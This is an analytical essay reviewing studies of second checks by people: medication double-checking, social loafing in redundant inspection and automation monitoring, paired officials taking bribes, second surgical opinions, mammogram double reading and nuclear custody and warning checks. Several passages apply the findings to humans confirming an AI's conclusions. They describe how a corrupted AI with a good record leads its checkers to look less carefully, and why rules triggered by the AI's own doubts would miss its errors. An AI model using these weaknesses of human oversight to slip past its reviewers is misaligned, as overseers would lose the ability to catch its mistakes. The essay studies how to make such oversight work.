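Shared blind spots cannot explain the early-career result, because even two people who missed exactly the same errors (a correlation of 1) would catch 73% between them, as many as one person alone. Chance could explain the drop to 67%, since the 95% confidence interval for that figure is 57% to 75%. The other explanation is that these nurses checked less carefully when they had a partner. The trial found direct evidence of this, as they detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two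 checkers. If they caught 73% alone, they caught only about 58% as first checkers and missed 42%. If the correlation between partners' misses is 0.5, a pair catches fewer errors than one of these nurses alone once each partner misses more than about 39%.

The formula counts any extra misses from reduced effort in pairs as correlation, so the figure of 0.49 for all nurses combines shared blind spots with social loafing. The estimate is also imprecise. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, pairs detected 11% more errors than single nurses, with a confidence interval from 1% to 21%. That range fits any correlation from about 0.4 to almost 1.

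Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs. The researchers concluded that double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal rule and that hospitals might gain more by strengthening single checks. That conclusion is reasonable for a ward that gives hundreds of doses a day. Five minutes matters much less when the decision is rare and a mistake could cut off a city's power, unless the delay itself does serious harm.

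An earlier, smaller trial gave a more favourable result. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses on a simulated adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Double-checking raised detection of a wrong dose from 9% to 33%, and of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, according to *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the American Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP). Both rates are higher than the 17% and 79% expected if two nurses caught errors independently, each at the single-checker rate.

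Pairs can do better than predicted for two independent checks if one nurse's vague doubt makes the other look again. But the result for the dose rests on small numbers. Only seven of the 21 pairs in the double-check group caught the wrong dose, compared with two of the 22 in the single-check group. If double-checking made no difference, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Four of the single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which probably narrowed the gap.

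The type of error matters at least as much as the number of checkers. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise within one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors that the surroundings make more likely, such as confusing two drugs with similar labels. A second person will rarely repeat the slip but may well misread the same label, even when checking independently. ISMP also cites detection rates of up to 95%, but those come from pharmacies, and no group in the 2026 trial came close to that rate.

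A Canadian simulation found an even sharper contrast between checking that a pump matches the doctor's order and checking that the order is right. An actor playing a nurse programmed chemotherapy pumps, and ten real nurses checked them with a checklist. They caught 80% to 90% of the pump programming mistakes. Adding an instruction to compare the patient's armband with the drug label raised detection of wrong patients from 15% to 80%. But some of the doctors' orders were clinically wrong, and the nurses caught none of them in 30 chances. A printed reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense did not help.

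The researchers had also tried to make the check independent by rearranging the checklist so that the second nurse would read the pump before seeing the prescription. This did not improve detection of programming errors. They concluded that the nurse could still see what she expected when she compared her completed list with the prescription. Reading the pump first may be of little use if the nurse then makes the comparison carelessly.

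### Searching images with and without a partner's marks

The nurse trials compared one checker with two, but did not test what happens when the second person sees the first one's answer. Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using a task modelled on breast screening, in which two radiologists may read the same X-rays.

Participants in Berlin searched 320 grainy images for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. Only one image in ten contained an E. The images were blurred, and participants used the mouse to move a sharpening tool over them, so the computer could record how much of each image they examined and for how long. A coloured frame warned people who took too long, but they could keep searching.

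In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. The second inspectors made a blinded check, since they saw none of their partner's marks. The computers were not actually connected, and Cymek combined the partners' results afterwards. Inspectors in neither position showed any loafing. Everyone spent about the same time on each image, and the inspectors in teams found slightly more letters than people working alone, though chance could explain the difference.

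People working alone found 40% of the letters, and the combined pairs found 71%. Two independent solo searchers would have found about 64%. The pairs did better because each member happened to find more than the solo searchers did, not because the partners helped each other. Based on the members' own detection rates, the correlation between their misses was below 0.1, far lower than among the nurses. But these partners never spoke, and each was searching for a letter anyone could recognise once they found it.

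In the second experiment, Cymek showed the second inspectors marks that supposedly came from their partner, which made theirs a primed check. The marks followed a script. For the first three-quarters of the images they were all correct, and in the last quarter they stopped, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. This left nine letters for the second inspector to find unaided. The results for 57 participants were as follows:

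| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Letters found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

The second inspectors searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Part of the gap came from the first inspectors, who seem to have worked harder because a partner would see their marks. The second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than either other group. They may have come to see their job as confirming marks and added a new one only when sure.

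Blinding made little difference to what the pairs found. In the last quarter of the images, blinded pairs found 70% of the letters and primed pairs found 67%. Both kinds of pair found more than people working alone, because one person missed so many letters that a partner making slightly less effort could still find many of them. The pairs also used twice the labour, and Cymek did not test whether one person with twice as long would have done as well.

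This near-tie is weak evidence that priming is harmless. The scripted partner left letters out but never marked anything falsely, so the second inspectors never had to reject a wrong answer. The experiment tested only whether people keep looking after a partner has found nothing. It could not show whether they would accept a partner's false report, as an operator does when signing off an AI's false alarm about an intruder.

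### Sharing the watch over an automated process

Loafing was stronger in experiments that gave people several tasks at once. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe a typical set-up, which imitates the control room of a chemical plant. A participant has three tasks, one of which is to monitor a highly reliable automated process and cross-check its decisions. Some participants do this alone, while others believe a partner is watching the same process.

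In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, 46 people monitored an automated system. Those who believed they had a partner cross-checked the automation less than those who worked alone, and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. A third group also had a partner but expected the experimenters to record each person's performance and report it back. This group cross-checked more than the partnered group that expected no feedback.

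Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found a larger effect. People who shared the monitoring each found about 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. Pairs did no better than one person, and the number of decisions cross-checked by at least one partner did not differ significantly from the number cross-checked by a single monitor. Pairs did have an advantage when members expected feedback on their own performance.

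A 25% drop is not enough to explain why the second person added nothing. Suppose someone working alone finds 60% of failures, and each member of a pair finds 45%. If their misses were independent, the pair would still find 1 − 0.55² ≈ 70%. A 25% drop cancels the benefit only if a lone monitor already catches about 89% of failures. Otherwise, the partners must have tended to check the same things and miss the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect the pairs' advantage.

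Two aviation studies, by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) and Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001), also found no benefit from a second person. Cymek reports that two-person crews monitoring automation detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. The researchers suggested that crew members had made less effort to cross-check the autopilot, but they did not measure effort directly. Automation bias could produce the same result if both crew members trusted the autopilot without relying on each other. Telling people that their individual performance counts might reduce loafing, but it would not necessarily make them trust a machine less.

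Later experiments had people check one after the other instead of at the same time. In a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, which Cymek summarises, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who could not see their partner's ratings did not slacken, whether they checked first or second. Those who saw the ratings of a reliable first inspector checked much less than people working alone, and did not spend the time they saved on their other tasks. The pairs still checked more chemicals and found more defects than individuals did.

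This loafing was worse than in the image search, perhaps because the participants were busier. The alerts were also less precise. They indicated only that a product was faulty, so verifying one meant checking every measurement, while a mark in the image search showed exactly where to look. Cymek had expected precise marks to encourage more loafing, because they make it easy to skip the rest of the image. But the image search produced less, which suggests that workload mattered more.

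### Why people slacken

Research on social loafing is much older than research on automation. Psychologists found that people pull a rope less hard and clap more quietly in a group than alone. The usual explanation is that people try less when nobody can tell what they contributed, or when their effort seems unlikely to change the result.

The checking experiments support the idea that people put more effort into checking when others will see their work, and less when they think they are not needed. Expected feedback made people cross-check more, and first inspectors in the image search spent more time on each image when a partner would see their marks. Researchers have tested the effect of not being needed by varying how reliable the other checker is. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) had people look for errors in documents that someone else had already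 checked. When the first checker was highly reliable, the second spent less time and missed more errors, but this did not happen when the first was less reliable.

People seem to judge a partner more by the work they see than by what they are told about the partner. In a German study of ultrasonic inspection, researchers told some second inspectors that a highly experienced colleague had already examined the images of a copper part. The colleague had found only 66% of the flaws. The second inspectors could see that flaws had been missed, and they found as many as others who had heard nothing about the colleague's experience. In some experiments, people have even worked harder to make up for a weak partner.

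An AI's good record can therefore both make its checker look less carefully and tempt them to sign off despite their own findings. If the AI is corrupted after months of being right, its checker will be in the same position as the second person in Conte and Jacobs's experiment, who came after someone reliable.

Loafing may be partly deliberate. In Cymek's second image experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone. First inspectors averaged 6.1 and second inspectors 5.2, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If people know they are doing less, a manager might persuade them to work harder by showing them what earlier checkers missed. But when asked about their effort in general, second inspectors reported as much as everyone else, so an organisation can't rely on asking its checkers whether they were careful.

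### Pairs of officials who take bribes

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, the partners could let an error through by checking too little. Banks and governments also use the four-eyes principle to prevent dishonesty. In those cases, the check can also fail because two officials talk each other into something that one of them would have refused alone.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this principle with 192 participants in Munich. In each round, a player in the role of a firm could send an official a bribe of up to 12 points, which the experimenters tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and then choose whether to do the firm a favour. The favour cost the official 4 points, earned the firm 16 and took 24 from the public, which was represented by four other participants or, in some sessions, a donation to Doctors without Borders.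 The same players met for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

In the four-eyes version, two officials first voted separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's vote and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute, after which either could still block the deal.

Lone officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs in which either official could veto a deal completed 47% when each received the full bribe and 42% when they had to split it. If the two officials had each agreed independently a quarter of the time, pairs would have completed only about 6%.

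Most of the increase came after the first vote. Both officials supported the deal from the start, and went through with it, in only 24% of cases with the full bribe and 22% with the split bribe. If the first votes had been final, pairs would have been about as corrupt as lone officials. But when the officials disagreed at first, the one who opposed the deal gave way, despite having a veto, and the deal went ahead in 73% of cases with the full bribe and 53% with the split bribe.

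The chat messages, which Schikora sorted into 132 statements, suggest why. Only about 12% of the statements mentioned the harm to others. When somebody did mention it, a partner usually answered that cooperating with the firm would bring more money in later rounds, and 82% of those exchanges ended in a corrupt deal. Schikora concludes that groups are better than individuals at finding a profitable strategy and that arguments for profit are the ones that persuade.

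The experiment measures completed deals, not dishonesty as such, so if a lone official took the firm's money and did nothing in return, that counted as a failed deal. Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly in how they responded to the offer of a bribe, but pairs were more likely to do the favour they had been bribed for. The public still lost more with pairs, because it lost 24 points when officials did the favour and only 4 when they took a bribe without doing it.

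The game also gave both officials a share of the profit and no risk of being caught, only a small fixed cost. A bank's checker normally gains nothing from releasing a false payment and may lose their job over it. Schikora's result is therefore more a warning about checkers who share the maker's incentives than about four-eyes rules in general. It also suggests recording each person's decision before they talk. The first votes in later rounds may already have reflected earlier conversations, so the experiment can't show how well this would work.

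Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, had two people decide together on the briber's side instead of the official's. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. In Schikora's experiment, by contrast, repeated play helped officials sustain corruption. Neither experiment supports the claim that a second decision-maker reliably prevents bribery.

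### Students, strangers and planted errors

The experiments are better at comparing pairs with individuals than at predicting how many errors either would catch at work. People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, and the experiments included frequent errors or targets. In the 2026 trial, the nurses had more than one chance to detect an error for every two doses. In Cymek's image search, one image in ten contained a target. Breast screening, by comparison, finds only three to five cancers in every thousand cases, and an operator confirming an AI's alarms might go years without seeing a corrupted one.

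Participants also know they are being watched, which makes social loafing hard to reproduce in a laboratory, as researchers point out in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, an article about a related experiment with a robot. Cymek adds that measuring the problem properly would require testing skilled workers in their usual jobs. Loafing could well be worse there, since even under observation, in a session of only about an hour, the average time participants spent on each image in her blinded image search fell from 8.8 seconds in the first quarter to 6.9 in the last.

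Cymek's participants came from a university's pool of volunteers, and many were students. They had no professional licence to lose and no patient to harm, which might have made them less careful than radiologists. They also didn't know their partners, so they had less reason to trust them too much than colleagues with years of friendship or a difference in seniority might. These effects are opposite, and the experiments can't show which is stronger. The nurse trials avoid the first problem by using professionals, but a nurse who expects planted errors may check more carefully than she would at the end of a real shift.

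Experimenters also know which errors they planted, so they can count misses. But planted errors tend to be ones that a careful person can recognise from the materials provided. An AI's false conclusion may come with readings that all agree with it, much as the clinically wrong chemotherapy orders could match both the label and the pump.

Above all, the experimenters decided how people checked. In the 2026 trial, they could require two nurses to work separately, but on a real ward nobody watches to make sure that they do.

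## Hospital studies of double-checking and second opinions

Between April and September 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses around nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney and recorded how they checked 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double-check for most drugs. Its written policy set out each step and barred nurses from giving each other details of the drug beforehand. The observers noted whether each check was independent, primed by such details, incomplete or missing. A reviewer later compared each dose with the patient's chart to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

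The nurses double-checked nearly all of the 3,563 doses for which the policy required it, but almost never independently. Of those doses, 92.5% got a primed check and only 36 (1%) got an independent one.

| | Doses | Share double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, others | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check required | 3,563 | 93.5% | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
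| Double-check optional | 1,577 | 26.4% | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without a double-check, adjusted for 13 features of the patients, nurses and circumstances. A ratio below 1 means the odds of an error were lower with a double-check. The error rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error.

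Required checks showed no significant association with errors, while checks that nurses chose to make were associated with 29% lower odds of an error. Only seven of the 416 optional checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the difference. The difference could be due to chance, since estimates at least this far apart would occur more than a quarter of the time if the true odds ratios were equal.

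The contrast could also come from which doses nurses chose to double-check. Nurses were more likely to make an optional check when they were not multitasking, and they may make fewer errors at these calmer times whether or not anyone checks. For example, half the optional doses might be given at calm times, with 25 errors per 100, and half at hurried times, with 45. If nurses double-checked 42% of the calm doses and 10% of the hurried ones, the double-checked doses would have 29 errors per 100 and the others 37. These rates match the table, even though the checks in this example prevent no errors. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, but they could not adjust for things nobody recorded, such as how careful a nurse was or how simple the dose looked.

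Selection can also hide a benefit of double-checking. Nurses with less than two years' experience made more optional checks, perhaps because they were unsure, and doubtful doses probably contain more errors to begin with. Where the policy required a check, only 231 doses went without a complete one, and nurses may have skipped it when the dose looked safe. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which nurses skipped checks when they thought the risk was low or trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy.

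Westbrook (2026) argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She bases this on the Sydney study, which she and her colleagues carried out. The time spent on checks supports her argument. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital. But the study is almost entirely about primed checks, because there were too few independent ones to analyse. In the 2026 simulation trial, experienced nurses caught more errors when they checked independently in pairs, though nurses with less than five years' experience did not.

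### Earlier trials and the argument over them

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues looked for every hospital study of double-checking published up to October 2018 and found thirteen. They rated only three as good quality and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double-checking reduces errors. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients.

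The largest study was a trial by Kruse and colleagues (1992), which covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for elderly patients. Nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without it, so the second nurse prevented a little under one error per 1,000 doses. In a time study on a geriatric ward, double-checking took about 17 extra nurse-hours per 1,000 doses. Together, these results imply roughly 20 hours of extra work for each error prevented. The true figure may be lower, because Kruse and colleagues relied partly on incident reports and probably missed many errors.

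Modic and colleagues (2016) compared hospital units that gave insulin with and without a double-check. The odds of an error were 28% lower with a double-check, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the same nurse giving many injections. They also counted errors from nurses' anonymous reports in the double-check group and from patient records in the other, so part of the difference may be errors that nobody reported.

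The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replied that most of these studies had not separated primed from independent checks. More than half also covered all types of drugs, whereas ISMP recommends independent checks only for a few dangerous ones. The objection is fair, because a study of primed checks on vitamins is poor evidence about independent checks on insulin.

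ISMP also claims that all seven studies comparing double with single checks found fewer errors with double checks, which somewhat overstates the evidence. In twelve rural American hospitals, nine of the ten errors made under double-checking still reached the patient, compared with 16 of 23 under single-checking. In a children's imaging unit, the number of errors staff caught fell from four a month to one after double-checking became compulsory, which could mean that staff made fewer errors or that they missed more of them.

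The best evidence supporting ISMP comes from Härkänen and colleagues (2015), who observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double-check. But the checks were not randomly assigned, so selection is a problem here too. ISMP describes the checks as independent, but the Sydney researchers write that the Finnish study did not define what it counted as a double-check.

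### Wards that give up the second nurse

A children's intensive care unit in Grand Rapids, Michigan, stopped requiring double-checks for most of its high-risk drugs. Over five years, the hospital had run at least four projects to make nurses follow the double-checking rule, with no appreciable change in error rates. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes how the software locked the first nurse's computer until a second nurse signed off. Finding a second nurse took between 2 and 32 minutes. A nurse waiting at a locked screen with a child's medicine ready has good reason to care more about getting the signature than about having the medicine checked carefully.

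In the first year of single-checking, the reported error rate for the affected drugs fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. But over the full 40 months, which covered 37,968 doses given to 4,417 children, the researchers found no significant difference in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. A double-check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.9 minutes for a single check.

This evidence is weaker than the number of children suggests, because the researchers counted only the errors that staff reported. A second nurse can report mistakes she notices, so removing the second nurse may lower the number of reported errors while more mistakes go unnoticed. Observers in Sydney counted about 70 errors per 100 doses, while staff in Michigan reported about one. The two hospitals defined errors differently, but unreported errors probably account for much of the gap.

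*Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2024) gives another explanation, which is that barcode scanners and computers that calculate doses already do much of the second nurse's work. It also describes an error that a scanner cannot catch. A doctor ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. Nobody checked the order itself, and the computer confirmed the patient, drug and dose because they matched it. The nurse gave the injection and only afterwards wondered whether the dose made sense for this patient. She then tested his blood sugar and gave him glucose.

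Nurses on the Michigan unit could still ask a colleague when they had doubts, and 92% said they felt encouraged to ask questions. The unit also kept its old procedures for chemotherapy and intravenous feeding. Its experience supports dropping a routine check, but it doesn't support having every nurse work alone.

English hospitals have a similar rule and similar trouble with it. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, analysed the policies of 82 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals. All of them required double-checks for some drugs, but only 63% asked for the check to be independent, and only 26% explained how to make it independent or why independence matters. Halligan and colleagues also surveyed 48 medication safety officers, of whom 4% thought that staff always followed the policy. One suspected that, instead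 of asking "what is this?", nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?", which primes the colleague to expect morphine.

Every policy covered controlled drugs such as morphine, where the second nurse is also there to prevent theft. A primed check, in which she has already heard about the dose, can still prevent theft because a nurse who wants to steal morphine has to deceive or recruit her. A hospital that drops the second nurse because she catches few dosing errors could lose this protection against theft, which these studies did not measure.

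Double-checking medicines costs the NHS between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year, according to ISRCTN's trial registry entry for an English study, *Safe administration of medicines intervention* (2026). The study is part of a five-year programme to find out whether hospitals can reduce double-checking without harming patients (Halligan, Baxter and colleagues, 2025). Under its protocol, *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026), six wards or services in three trusts will make single-checking the default and remove the second signature from their software. Nurses who are unsure of a calculation can ask a colleague about that step alone. Observers will watch nurses give drugs before and after the change. This stage has no control group, and the researchers had not begun recruiting in August 2026. A randomised trial is due to follow.

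### Second surgical opinions

A nurse double-checking a dose usually compares it with the order, but a surgeon giving a second opinion examines the patient again and can reject the recommendation to operate. Eugene McCarthy, a doctor at Cornell's medical centre in New York, began a second-opinion programme in the early 1970s and described it as the first in the United States. Trade unions and large employers, who paid for many workers' operations, took up the idea. McCarthy presented fourteen years of results, from more than 50,000 second opinions, at the hearing recorded in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985).

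Some programmes required a second opinion before certain elective (non-emergency) operations. In these programmes, the second surgeon did not confirm the need for surgery in 14% to 18% of cases. McCarthy's team followed patients for up to five years, and between two-thirds and almost 80% of those without confirmation did not have the operation in that time. So about 9 to 14 of every 100 patients whose surgeons recommended an operation avoided it after the second surgeon disagreed, though some of them might have decided against it anyway.

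Disagreement was more common when patients could choose whether to get a second opinion. In a voluntary programme for car workers in Michigan, the second surgeon did not confirm 30% of the recommendations. Patients who doubt they need an operation are probably more likely to seek another opinion, and their doubts may be well founded. But only 1% to 3% of eligible patients used voluntary programmes. For every 1,000 recommendations, a voluntary programme would therefore produce at most nine disagreements, and a compulsory one at least 140.

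McCarthy also claimed a "sentinel effect", meaning that surgeons recommend fewer operations when they know that somebody will review them. His evidence was that surgical claims fell by 10% to 18% after programmes began. Yet the patients who avoided surgery after a disagreement would by themselves account for a fall of 9% to 14%, which leaves little for deterrence to explain unless the claims included many operations outside the programme. His better example was the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, where hysterectomies fell by more than half after a medical committee began monitoring the reasons for them. Deterrence is the more natural explanation there, because the committee monitored surgeons and did not advise patients.

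McCarthy estimated that compulsory second-opinion programmes produced $2.63 in benefits for every dollar spent. A third of that was productivity gains, so the medical savings alone came to about $1.75. He was evaluating a kind of programme he had invented, and the wider research was not much stronger. Barton and Newhouse (1989), in *Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, reviewed the literature for a report Congress had requested on such programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes. A critical review of these studies found that every one fell short in its control group, its measures of cost and outcome, or its length and scale.

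Thirteen state Medicaid agencies adopted compulsory second-opinion programmes, but the second opinion was not always binding. When the second surgeon disagreed, some schemes required a third opinion, others asked a review body to decide whether the insurer would pay, and others let the patient go ahead with surgery.

More recent studies of second opinions for back surgery have conflicting results. According to the review *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, Marnitz and Wagner found that 44% of patients who got a second opinion had surgery within a year, compared with 75% of those who did not. The patients had requested these opinions themselves, so people who hoped to avoid surgery may have been more likely to seek them. Surgery rates fell by 29% after one insurer began a second-opinion scheme and rose by 9% with another insurer's scheme.

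### Which surgeon was right

When two surgeons disagree, at least one is wrong or the case is a close one, but the disagreement doesn't show which surgeon to believe. Suppose 90 of every 100 recommended operations would help the patient, and a second surgeon wrongly rejects 9 of those and correctly rejects 7 of the other 10. The surgeons will disagree in 16 cases, and in 9 of them a patient who follows the second opinion will miss a useful operation. Now suppose only 80 of the operations would help, and the second surgeon rejects none of those and 16 of the other 20. The surgeons again disagree in 16 cases, but the second surgeon is right in all of them. McCarthy's disagreement rate of 14% to 18% is consistent with either example.

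The programmes also sent patients to a second surgeon only when the first had recommended an operation, not when the first had advised against one. They could prevent unnecessary operations but could not find needed ones that the first surgeon had missed, so a fall in the number of operations was almost inevitable.

To learn which doctor was right, researchers need to know what happened to the patients. Thomas Graboys, a Harvard cardiologist, told the senators about 100 people whose doctors had recommended a coronary bypass. After his team gave a second opinion, 76 chose treatment without surgery, and 75 of those were alive 6 to 38 months later. Most of them evidently did not need a bypass urgently. But about 90% of the patients had come to the team on their own initiative, and the study had no comparable, randomly chosen group that had the operation, so Graboys could not show that surgery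 would have left them worse off.

*Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* describes a São Paulo hospital where a rehabilitation doctor and an orthopaedic surgeon independently assessed each of 485 patients whose surgeons had recommended spinal surgery. The diagnosis differed from the first surgeon's in 60% of cases. For 40% of the patients, both assessors advised treatment without surgery or found no spinal condition, and they referred the rest to a panel. Two independent rejections are stronger evidence against operating than one, but the assessors worked in the same programme and may have shared its standards for when to operate.

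Agreement between doctors can mislead for the same reason. Larry Penberthy, a mountaineer from Seattle, told the Senate committee that he collected six opinions after a cardiologist pressed him to have a bypass. Five of the six doctors missed that years of climbing had enlarged two side arteries, which carried blood around his blockages. He warned the senators that a second doctor may follow the same surgical fashion as the first, or even be his partner in the practice.

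### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening gives researchers a better idea of who was right, because they can compare radiologists' decisions with later biopsies and with cancers that appear before the next screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram.

The benefit of a second radiologist depends on how disagreements are settled. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 50 have cancer. Each radiologist working alone would find 40 of the cancers and wrongly recall 4% of the healthy women, about 400, for further tests. If their errors are independent and either can recall a woman, the pair finds 48 cancers but recalls about 780 healthy women. If a third, equally good radiologist settles each disagreement instead, the programme finds about 45 cancers and recalls fewer than 50 healthy women.

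Arbitration by a third reader has the same result as a majority vote among three, because the third vote matters only when the first two differ. It also takes much less work than having three people read everything, since the third radiologist in this example sees only about 780 of the 10,000 examinations. The gains should be smaller in real programmes, because radiologists tend to miss the same faint cancers, and an image that two of them disagreed on may be hard for the third as well.

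Breast-screening programmes differ in whether the second radiologist can see the first one's decision. A fair comparison of blinded and unblinded second readings has to count the women recalled for further tests as well as the cancers found, because if blinded pairs found more cancers, they might be reading more closely or might only be more willing to recall women.

### Why some checks helped

Independence cannot fully explain why some checks help, because the optional checks that were associated with fewer errors in Sydney were almost all primed. How easily the second person can disagree may also matter.

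The second radiologist reads the image itself and records a decision, and the programme has a rule for handling disagreements. A second nurse often sees only what a colleague shows her, and she must raise any doubts with someone who is waiting to give the drug. Hospital staff interviewed for *Double checking medicines* described deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time. Recording each person's answer separately would reduce the deference, since a junior nurse would have to write down her own reading before learning what a senior nurse thought.

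ISMP blames much of the trouble on the number of checks. The required checks in the Sydney hospital came to about 1,250 a day. Being interrupted may matter as much as the number of checks. The second nurse usually has to leave her own patients to help with someone else's, whereas a radiologist's job for the session is to read images. Operators who confirm an AI's conclusions between other tasks would be more like the nurse.

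Letting people ask for a check when they have doubts avoids most of that burden, and both the Sydney nurses and the Michigan car workers provide some evidence that such checks are more productive. But this depends on the first person having doubts when something is wrong. A corrupted AI may report none, so a rule that required a second check only when the AI reported doubts would miss the conclusions that most need checking.

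## The incident record of nuclear launch control and missile warning

Nuclear forces require two kinds of second check, whether or not anyone has doubts. Custody checks control who can move, arm or fire a weapon. Warning checks test whether an attack that appears on a computer screen is real. Only warning checks resemble confirming an AI's conclusion, so even a perfect custody record would be weak evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes.

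### Four missed checks at Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. It was supposed to carry twelve cruise missiles without nuclear warheads, six on a pylon (a rack) under each wing, but the six on one pylon still had their warheads.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), written by advisers to the Pentagon, traces the mistake to a change of schedule. Staff at Minot had decided to send a different pylon because some of its parts were closer to their expiry date. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews worked from each day. The crews therefore collected a pylon that nobody had prepared. Four groups should have noticed:

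| Group | Required check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opened the store | Verify the status of every weapon before any other work began, which takes about 45 minutes | Did not check properly and missed the warheads |
| Convoy crew, which towed the missiles | Verify the payload, then connect the trailer | Connected the trailer while the first check was still under way |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payload before accepting it | Did not follow the procedure |
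| Aircrew | Verify every missile on both pylons | Reportedly looked only at the pylon without warheads |

If each group had independently missed one such mistake in ten, all four would have missed it only once in 10,000 times. But their errors were not independent, because all four believed the missiles were harmless. The base's safeguards had also weakened. Crews had once marked harmless missiles with orange cones and several placards, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, although it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles. Some crews did not think "verify" required them to look.

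The convoy crew at Barksdale also had good reason to expect harmless missiles, but they followed the procedure and found the warheads. The check could catch the mistake even when the people doing the checking expected nothing wrong. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed handovers with serial numbers. This might help because, unlike writing "verified", reading a serial number requires a person to look at the missile.

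### The third officer on B-59

A more famous custody case occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, on 27 October 1962, when American warships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead and had lost contact with Moscow. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, is said to have concluded that war had begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to consent to firing it, and Vasili Arkhipov was the only one who refused. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and happened to be on board. The other two were Savitsky and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov.

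The evidence for this version is thin. The story of Savitsky's order comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on the submarine, whose recollections appeared forty years later. Orlov said the captain calmed down after consulting both of the other officers, and he did not describe a vote that Arkhipov blocked. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it, and he did not claim to have used a veto. Veterans of other submarines have doubted Orlov's story, and they disagree about whether a captain could fire without permission from Moscow.

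If the three-officer rule existed, a veto may have prevented a nuclear attack by B-59; otherwise, Arkhipov helped as a respected colleague without formal power. Either way, he had no better evidence than Savitsky, the captain, about whether war had begun, because he was in the same submarine and heard the same explosions. He could question Savitsky's reasoning but could not confirm or refute his conclusion.

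### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

Missile warning officers try to get that missing evidence from sensors that work in different ways. American satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars later track the missile itself. The military calls this dual phenomenology because the sensors detect different physical phenomena. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater, who had investigated a series of false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee, describe it as a fundamental feature of the American system.

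Checking satellites and radar against each other works because they tend to make different errors. A satellite can register something hot in the atmosphere or on the ground as a rocket motor, but a radar will not track it as a missile. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which a heat sensor would not have registered as a launch. If each kind of sensor gave one ten-minute false alarm a week, and the errors were independent, the two alarms would overlap only about once in ten years.

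Waiting for confirmation reduces the time left to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia, and the first radars to detect it would do so several minutes after the satellites. A missile from a submarine can arrive much sooner and destroy the command posts while they are waiting for confirmation.

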